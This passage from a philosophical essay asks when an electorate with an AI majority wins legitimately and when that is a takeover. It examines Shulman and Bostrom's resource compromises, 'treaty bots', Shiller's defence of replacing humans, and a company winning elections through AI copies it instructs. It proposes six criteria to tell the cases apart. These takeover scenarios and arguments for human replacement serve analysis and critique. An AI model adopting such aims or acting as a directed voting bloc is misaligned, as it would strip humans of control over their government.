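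The division between human and AI voters may also matter less than these arguments suppose. Forty million humans voted for the winning party, and no individual controlled the old government either. A retired teacher who wants lower rents may have more in common with AI voters who want cheap electricity than with human landlords. Losing the human majority hurts her on questions where people's physical needs conflict with the needs of software, such as how to use farmland or water, but perhaps not on other questions.

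### Whether the goodwill would last

An AI majority's goodwill could fail to protect humans because, as Caviola points out, digital minds might need far less than humans to live well. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. AI voters who cared equally about everyone could then vote to spend the next power station on digital minds, without any ill will toward humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on a simple utilitarian view, the right policy would be to transfer everything to such efficient beings and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

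Few voters are simple utilitarians. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and that hardly anyone considers this unfair. By the same principle, AI voters could pay humans a larger basic income because humans need more to survive. Caviola replies that such generosity has a limit. He thinks that if it cost a trillion dollars to give a small group of humans good lives, people might choose to phase the group out humanely. Whether AI voters kept supporting humans would then depend on the cost, which would rise as AI systems found better uses for the same land and energy.

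The AI voters might also change. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to erase old digital minds often and replace them with copies of the newest edition. The electorate that won the first election might be gone by the third, and whoever trained the new voters would have decided how they felt about humans. Human electorates also replace their members, but this takes decades and no developer chooses the new voters' attitudes.

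Someone could also manipulate a well-meaning AI majority. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on one copy of a digital mind until a manipulation worked, then use it on every other copy. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research organisation, one writer favours handing power to AIs that are smart, reflective and virtuous. A reader replies that none of these qualities would protect the AIs from a conspiracy to manipulate them. This is a good objection if the AIs are copies of one another. A diverse AI electorate would be safer, but also less likely to form a bloc.

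Small risks add up, too. If the chance that the majority stopped caring about humans were 1 per cent in each four-year term, its goodwill would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting 80 years. At 5 per cent a term, that chance falls to 36 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman think the risk per year could be high, because wars, revolutions and expropriations might come much faster in a digital society, and a human would have to live through an implausible number of them in one lifetime.

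### One ten-thousandth of everything

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that would protect human welfare with a tiny share of resources. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to digital minds that benefit from them far more efficiently, and giving 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. An ordinary human might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because advanced AI would make the total so large.

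The value of a 0.01 per cent share depends on that growth. Humans now own nearly the whole economy, so a ten-thousandth of it would match what they have today only after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. That would take over 300 years at 3 per cent a year, or about 35 years at 30 per cent. If the economy in the example had grown fourfold in its first ten years, switching to the 0.01 per cent rule then would leave humans with 1/2,500 of what they started with. A guarantee worth having would therefore begin as a fixed standard of living and only later become a share of the economy.

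The critique also objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain why holding 0.01 per cent of all wealth would be 90 per cent as good for humans as holding all of it. Presumably they think extra wealth matters less to people who already have a great deal. But Bostrom had earlier suggested that future humans might find expensive new ways to live much better, in which case the rest would still matter. The supply of some goods also doesn't grow with the economy. Humans who held a ten-thousandth of all wealth could be immensely rich in medicine and entertainment and still be outbid for every house by the sea.

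In their later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman list several possible minimum shares, and they think the case for each is weaker the larger the share. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, or 0.0008 per cent in total for eight billion people. Another is about 10 per cent for humanity as a whole, a thousand times the 0.01 per cent in the original compromise. This range suggests that the original figure was only an illustration of how little might be enough.

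Shulman and Bostrom recognise that an agreement is worth little if the stronger side can cancel it. They propose creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and design later generations to want the same. They also describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement such as a guarantee of minority rights, whose exact copies would keep enforcing it indefinitely. They warn that the same technology could enforce tyranny. If the two sides built a treaty bot together, the cleverer side could hide a flaw that the other could not find. They suggest that the less capable side design the bot and the other side inspect it, but if humans were the less capable side, they might not be able to build one good enough.

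### Engineered consent

A supermajority designed to want the compromise would not be a free electorate in the ordinary sense. Shulman and Bostrom raise this objection themselves and compare the plan with genetically engineering children to hold particular attitudes, which most people would find more troubling than teaching those attitudes. They reply that parents can leave a child's inclinations to nature, but programmers must give a digital mind some preferences. They add that a digital mind could be more unified than a human, so that a built-in respect for humans would not conflict with suppressed wishes or cause it distress.

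The second reply is stronger than the first. Programmers have to make choices, but they don't have to choose how a mind will vote on the distribution of property. If a generation of humans altered their children's genes so that the children would always vote for generous pensions, that would be cheating, even if the pensions were fair.

In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman accept that informed consent is not a reliable protection when someone has engineered that consent, though they deny that giving AI systems particular motivations is wrong in general. *Digital Minds*, a survey of open questions, reports the stronger view that creating sophisticated conscious beings to serve humans as willing thralls could be a moral tragedy even if they consented enthusiastically.

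The more digital minds give up, the more their engineered consent has to justify. Servitude would take nearly everything from them, so only their agreement could excuse it, and agreement that their maker installed is no excuse. The 0.01 per cent share is small enough that minds nobody had engineered might well agree to it, as humans agree to support the elderly or, in Shulman and Bostrom's examples, white rhinos and the British royal family. The engineering would then keep a fair bargain stable instead of making an unfair one look acceptable. This defence is weaker at a 10 per cent share, and it fails for a design that makes AI voters back whatever humans want.

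The makers of an AI majority built to protect human interests would govern through it, as would a company that held the weights of AI voters. Other humans would be no more able to replace the makers than to replace the AIs.

### Arguments that replacement would be good

Some philosophers think humans should be willing to give up more than their majority. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, a philosophy magazine article, Eric Dietrich argued that the best thing for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. Shiller makes the most careful case for replacing humans in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017).

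Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, and that these minds need not inherit human faults such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary prejudice. He then appeals to a view most people accept, that it is wrong to harm future generations badly for a small gain to ourselves, even when our choices also determine who will be born. He sees no good way to accept this but reject a duty to benefit future generations greatly when we would lose comparatively little. Since humans need land, food and energy that could support better artificial lives, he concludes that we should engineer our own extinction.

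His thesis is milder than it sounds. He does not justify forcing anyone or ask anyone to die early, and he thinks a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have natural children. Humanity would shrink over generations, living comfortably alongside its artificial descendants. He says replacement would be the good and decent thing to do, but does not commit himself to a strict obligation.

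Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives life depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections helped, and that evolution is unlikely to have hit on the right amount. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that starting afresh is probably easier, and that improved humans would still need a great deal of food and space. The third is that diversity is valuable. He replies that artificial minds could vary far more than humans do, and that small token communities of humans could remain.

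Shiller's conclusion follows if one grants his premises, and he admits that readers may treat it as a reason to reject one of them. The weakest is that living humans would lose comparatively little. Many people care about their grandchildren and about a human future beyond them, so if that future ended, they would lose much more than comfort in old age could make up for. Shiller attributes this attachment to a bias like favouring one's own race, but people can want their family or language to continue without thinking that others are worth less. John Danaher shows that one can value artificial descendants without wanting them to replace us. He argues that creating them could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would go on after ours.

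The well-meaning majority in the example could put Shiller's thesis into practice without forcing anybody. It could end child benefits, let schools close as pupil numbers fell, and offer generous payments to people who chose artificial children. If women had one child on average, the human population would roughly halve with each generation. The human assembly might object, and this could be the one time in ten when the government did not take its advice. Shiller ruled out replacement against the wishes of living people, but in this country AI voters would decide whether those wishes prevailed.

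## How to tell a legitimate result from a takeover

If an AI majority let humanity dwindle against people's wishes, that would be easy to call a takeover. Officials could also easily identify every election that AI voters decided, by counting the human ballots separately and seeing whether the result changed. But calling all of those elections takeovers would mean assuming that AI voters had no right to decide anything, which is the point in dispute.

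### Why "AI voters won" is not enough

Any large group can decide a close election. Many governments would have lost without the votes of pensioners or a single region, but people don't call their wins takeovers, because those voters were entitled to vote. If some AI systems are also entitled to vote, a government that wins with their help has won legitimately.

Emma, the human-like digital mind in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, would probably be entitled to vote. In their story, a company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, it confines and watches her, deceives her about her surroundings and reshapes her goals. Denying her a vote is one of ten ways they think the company may wrong her.

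They also consider the reply that mistreating Emma is the lesser evil, because treating her fairly might disempower humanity. They answer that people have often harmed outsiders for the good of their own group, and that we normally set a very high bar for harming some people for a possible benefit to others. This answer is weaker for voting than for the worst things the company does to Emma, since being denied a vote is a milder harm than being destroyed. But one Emma with one vote could hardly disempower anyone, and a law that made her copies share a vote would give her a say without letting her maker win an election by copying her.

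Mistaking a legitimate result for a takeover can also do serious harm. In 1987, Fiji's army removed a fairly elected government whose victory many indigenous Fijians saw as a takeover.

### No vote can settle who the voters are

The result of a referendum on whether AI systems should vote can depend on who draws up the list of voters. Suppose a country has 100 million humans and 150 million AIs, and that 30 per cent of the humans and 95 per cent of the AIs favour AI voting. If only humans take part, the proposal gets 30 per cent and fails. If everyone takes part, it gets 172.5 million votes out of 250 million, or 69 per cent, and passes. Holding an earlier referendum on who may take part would not solve the problem, because it would also need a list of voters.

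The difficulty of deciding who should get to vote is usually called the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, traces the name to a 1983 paper by the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes over boundaries. Robert Dahl reached a similar conclusion. Arrhenius gives the example of a referendum on Northern Ireland's future. An old-style unionist would want the whole United Kingdom to vote, or perhaps Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist, who could be just as sincere a democrat, would reject both electorates as a kind of gerrymander.

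Democratic theory needs a standard for who may vote, because without one even white-ruled Rhodesia would count as a democracy. To avoid that result, Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, proposes including everyone whose interests are affected. But who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on who votes. He therefore extends the principle to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Since no state could run such elections, he suggests that international law might compensate outsiders for the harm a state's decisions do to them.

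The main rival principle gives the vote to everyone the law binds, rather than everyone it affects. These groups can differ, as Goodin shows with a national fishing quota, which binds only domestic boats but also affects foreign ones.

Neither principle settles whether AI systems belong in the demos, because each needs a further premise about the kind of being it covers. A law on data centres affects a weather program as well as Emma, but the program presumably has no stake in the outcome. Under the rival principle, if the law can bind only legal persons, then Idaho and the other states that deny AI personhood have already excluded AI systems from the demos, and human voters have again decided the question in advance.

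Saunders (2012) adds in *Defining the demos* that only agents can have the vote, because democratic procedures are about the people's agency, and some beings with interests are not agents. An AI voter seems to need both interests and agency, and Emma has both. A system that could suffer but could not understand a law would deserve protection rather than a vote. If a system understood every law but had nothing at stake, it might make a good adviser.

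For most AI systems, nobody will know whether they are persons. Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, imagines a group of AI systems that are 15 per cent likely to be persons. Treating them as full equals would mean offering them a path to citizenship and the vote, although they are probably ordinary artefacts. Copying increases the risk. If 150 million copies share one design, either nearly all of them are persons or none is, so there is an 85 per cent chance that 150 million ballots come from things with nothing at stake. Counting each copy as 0.15 of a vote would limit the damage, but it would still give artefacts 22.5 million votes if the copies are not persons, and would give each copy too little if they are.

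Arrhenius does not accept Whelan's pessimism. He distinguishes democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, from democracy as a method of making decisions. A utilitarian can aim to maximise well-being and still follow rules of thumb, because nobody can calculate the effects of every act. Similarly, people can use a democratic ideal to judge one electorate better than another, even though no election could choose between them. The criteria below are rules of thumb like the utilitarian's. Most can be applied without knowing which systems are conscious. This is an advantage, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that regulation should not wait for a consensus that is unlikely to come.

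### Six criteria

An AI-backed victory looks more like a legitimate result, and less like a takeover, the more of these conditions hold:

1. Humans gave informed consent to extending the vote.
2. Nobody created the new voters in order to win.
3. No maker or leader directs their votes.
4. The winning side was open about its aims.
5. The losers' basic interests stay protected.
6. The government has a real chance of losing next time, including to a coalition of humans and AIs.

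Consent matters because humans already have the vote and would be giving up part of their influence. To give informed consent, they would need to know how many AI systems would qualify, who could make more of them, and whether a later parliament could reverse the decision. If a country agreed to a million AI voters, that consent would not cover 150 million. Developers could also influence what the public hears. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought companies might train AI systems not to express a desire for rights.

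A result can be legitimate without the consent of the existing voters. Swiss men rejected votes for women in national elections by about two to one in 1959 and accepted them by a similar margin in 1971. The men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, still refused women the vote in cantonal elections in 1990, until the federal court overruled them. Few people would say that the canton's next government came to power through a takeover. Existing voters' refusal counts for little when the excluded group has a clear claim to the vote, but an AI system's claim might be far from clear.

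The condition that nobody created the voters in order to win could penalize the new voters, who did nothing wrong by being created. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if an AI were like us in every way that matters morally, our having created it would not reduce our duties to it and would probably add to them. A fair rule would therefore limit what the maker gains without lowering the new voters' moral status. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of an AI might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, as with shared intellectual property, and a shared vote would fit that idea.

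One test for the motive is whether the copies would exist if there were no election. Copies that have run hospitals for years would pass, while copies that first appear a month before polling day would probably fail. But a developer could still consider votes when deciding how many hospital assistants to build. The test is even harder to apply to what Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, calls "fission-fusion monsters", beings that can divide and merge at will. Such a being could split into a million voters on polling day and merge again afterwards.

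AI systems' votes are directed if they follow the maker's wishes whatever the arguments. Being influenced is not the same as being directed, since human voters listen to unions, priests and newspapers, and all AI systems get their values partly from training. To test for direction, inspectors could give a sample of copies the same campaign material with the party names swapped, and see whether the copies followed the policies or the names.

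Vote totals alone are poor evidence that someone directed the voters. In Antelope, for example, both sides voted unanimously. A careful maker could also avoid suspicion by telling 55 per cent of its AI copies to vote one way and 45 per cent the other.

Openness about aims lets voters know what they are choosing, so concealment is a warning sign. But openness does not excuse a terrible programme. Hitler, for example, announced that heads would roll. For AI voters, openness would have to cover the instructions and training that shaped their politics as well as the party's manifesto.

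Basic interests include food, safety, and freedom to speak and organise. A government that violates them is unjust, but the violation alone is not a takeover, since democracies have mistreated minorities while holding every election on time. The violation becomes part of a takeover when it keeps people from contesting the next election. Detained deputies could not vote against the Enabling Act, and the humans who starve in Critch and Tsimerman's story could not have voted the machines out. The condition also protects AIs that lose an election, so a human majority that won and then deleted the AI voters would fail it.

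The chance of losing is the condition closest to the meaning of an electoral takeover. Humans need possible partners, but they do not have to be able to win alone, because no group in a mixed electorate can claim that. Suppose that all H human voters unite, a share p of the AIs votes against them, and the other AIs vote with them. By the vote formula, the humans lose once there are more than H/(2p − 1) AI voters. With 100 million humans, that threshold is a billion AI voters if the AIs split 55 to 45, but only about 143 million if they split 85 to 15. How divided the AIs are therefore matters more than whether they outnumber humans.

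### The historical cases

None of these cases involved manufactured voters, and only Oregon's involved imported voters, so the table provides little evidence about the first two criteria.

| Case | Consent to new voters | Not created to win | Not directed | Open aims | Basic interests | Can lose next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1933 | No new voters | Met | Failed: armed intimidation | Partly | Failed | Failed |
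| Hungary under Orbán | By act of parliament only | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Met, against the odds |
| Antelope, 1982 | Existing residence law | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Partly | Failed for the old residents |
| Wasco County, 1984 (attempt) | Existing residence law | Failed | Failed: pressure on recruits | Failed | Failed: poisoning | Never in office |
| Fiji, 1987 (Bavadra) | No new voters | Met | Met | Met | Met, in one month | Met |
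| Egypt, 2012–13 (Morsi) | No new voters | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Unknown |

Bavadra's government met the criteria best and lasted the shortest time. The regime that followed the coup claimed to prevent a takeover, but it fails the last criterion because its constitution reserved parliamentary majorities for ethnic Fijians.

Germany fails most clearly, although its voters were ordinary citizens whom nobody had created or imported, so a law that screened only new voters would not have stopped Hitler.

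Hungary's entry in the last column depends on hindsight, since an observer in 2022 could only have guessed whether Orbán would ever lose. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an account by the campaign group D-Hub, says Péter Magyar's supporters included former Fidesz supporters and people who had not voted before. A bloc of AIs that always voted would have no non-voters for an opposition to recruit.

Antelope's old residents had almost no chance of winning back the council, but they could move a few miles away to a place the newcomers did not control. People who lost control of a national government would have to emigrate.

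### Three elections won with 51 per cent

In each of the following examples, 100 million humans and 150 million AIs vote, and the winner gets 127.5 million votes. Humans have already approved AI voting in a fair referendum, and developers built the AIs over several years to do ordinary work.

In the mixed election, 55 per cent of the AIs and 45 per cent of the humans back the winner. In the instructed election, 85 per cent of the AIs back the winner because the company that made them told them to, and no humans do. The final election has the same votes as the mixed one, but the winner then cancels the next election.

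| Criterion | Mixed election | Instructed election | Final election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for the winner | 82.5 million AIs, 45 million humans | 127.5 million AIs | 82.5 million AIs, 45 million humans |
| Informed human consent | Met | Met only if voters knew that makers could instruct the AIs | Met |
| Not created to win | Met | Met, unless the company built extra copies for the vote | Met |
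| Not directed | Met, if inspectors find no hidden instructions | Failed | Met, on the same condition |
| Open aims | Met, if the winner does what it promised | Failed, unless the company published its instructions | Failed, unless the winner had announced the cancellation |
| Basic interests | Met, if rights and services continue | At the company's discretion | Political rights failed; the rest depends on the government |
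| Can lose next time | Met | Only if the company allows it or loses control of the AIs | Failed |

The mixed election is a legitimate result, although most humans voted for the loser, who would have won without the AIs' votes. Both groups are divided, and either could provide the votes for a change of government. If slightly more than 1 per cent of each group switched to the opposition, the government would lose. If no AI changed its vote, the opposition would need 57.5 per cent of the human vote, up from 55.

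The instructed election has the same margin, so its winner would also lose if just over 2.5 million of its supporters switched. But all of those supporters are AIs that follow one company. The 100 million humans and the 22.5 million AIs that voted the other way are already united, so they could gain votes only from the company's bloc. If the company doubled the bloc to 255 million before the next election, about 66 million of its copies would have to defect for it to lose. Calling this an AI takeover would be misleading, because the company governs.

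The company might reply that its AIs agreed to vote as it asked. Bradley and Saad doubt a similar defence of Emma's treatment, because a maker cannot get a mind's consent to the process that produces that consent. Emma's consent would also have to be informed, which is difficult if her maker deceives her, and it might not last as her psychology changed. They want stronger evidence than usual when the arrangement mainly benefits somebody else, as it does when a company gains a government from its AIs' consent.

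On election night, nobody could distinguish the final election from the mixed one. The winner took office legitimately and became a usurper later, when it cancelled the next election. Its victims include the 45 million humans and 82.5 million AIs who elected it, since they can no longer remove it. A government can postpone an election without cancelling it. Britain put off the general election due by 1940 until 1945, with the agreement of the main parties, and voters then removed the wartime prime minister. The difference depends on whether the opposition agreed, whether the delay has an end, and who can enforce that end.

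### Where the criteria conflict

AI systems might be entitled to vote even though the human electorate has not consented. If a court gave them the vote after a human referendum had refused it, the mixed election would fail the first criterion but could still meet all the others. If the AI voters were all like Emma, the court would have given the vote to people entitled to it, as the Swiss court did for the women of Appenzell Innerrhoden. If they were only 15 per cent likely to be persons, it would have risked letting non-persons decide who governs. The lack of consent should count for more in that case, and for more still if the ruling put no limit on copies, because the human electorate might not get another chance to object.

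Two of the criteria, openness and the chance of losing, conflict if the winner of the final election had promised to cancel the next one. The winner's 127.5 million supporters would have got what they voted for, and Kelsen would have refused to maintain democracy against the will of a majority. But the other 122.5 million voters would lose their vote too, as would everyone who became a voter later. The consent of 51 per cent on one day is too little to justify that, so the chance of losing should prevail.

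Suppose the company in the instructed election raises pensions and protects every human right. The losers' basic interests are safe, and people could reasonably prefer this government to a cruel one that could lose office. But it still fails the tests of direction and the chance of losing, and only the company can ensure that the good treatment lasts. The vote also casts doubt on the company's kindness, since none of the 100 million humans voted for it.

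How AI voters came to exist seems to matter mainly as evidence of who controls them now. A company might create voters in order to win an election, then find that they think for themselves and vote its party out. Their origin would be objectionable, but the plan would have failed, and taking away their vote would punish them for something their maker did. Hospital assistants with a blameless origin, on the other hand, could become a bloc that votes as someone directs after a single software update.

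The hardest conflict is over the remedy. In the instructed election, the opposition might eventually win and repeal the AI franchise to keep the company from ever governing again. The 150 million AI voters, including the 22.5 million who had sided with the humans, would then lose any chance of ever governing or choosing who governs. If those AIs were entitled to vote, the humans would have carried out an electoral takeover of their own. A narrower remedy would ban makers from instructing voters, remove the copies' weights from the company's control and hold a new election. This would correct the fault and let the AIs keep their votes, provided that inspectors could show that no instruction remained in the weights. The inspectors would have to check again before every election, and a government that depended on the bloc would appoint them.
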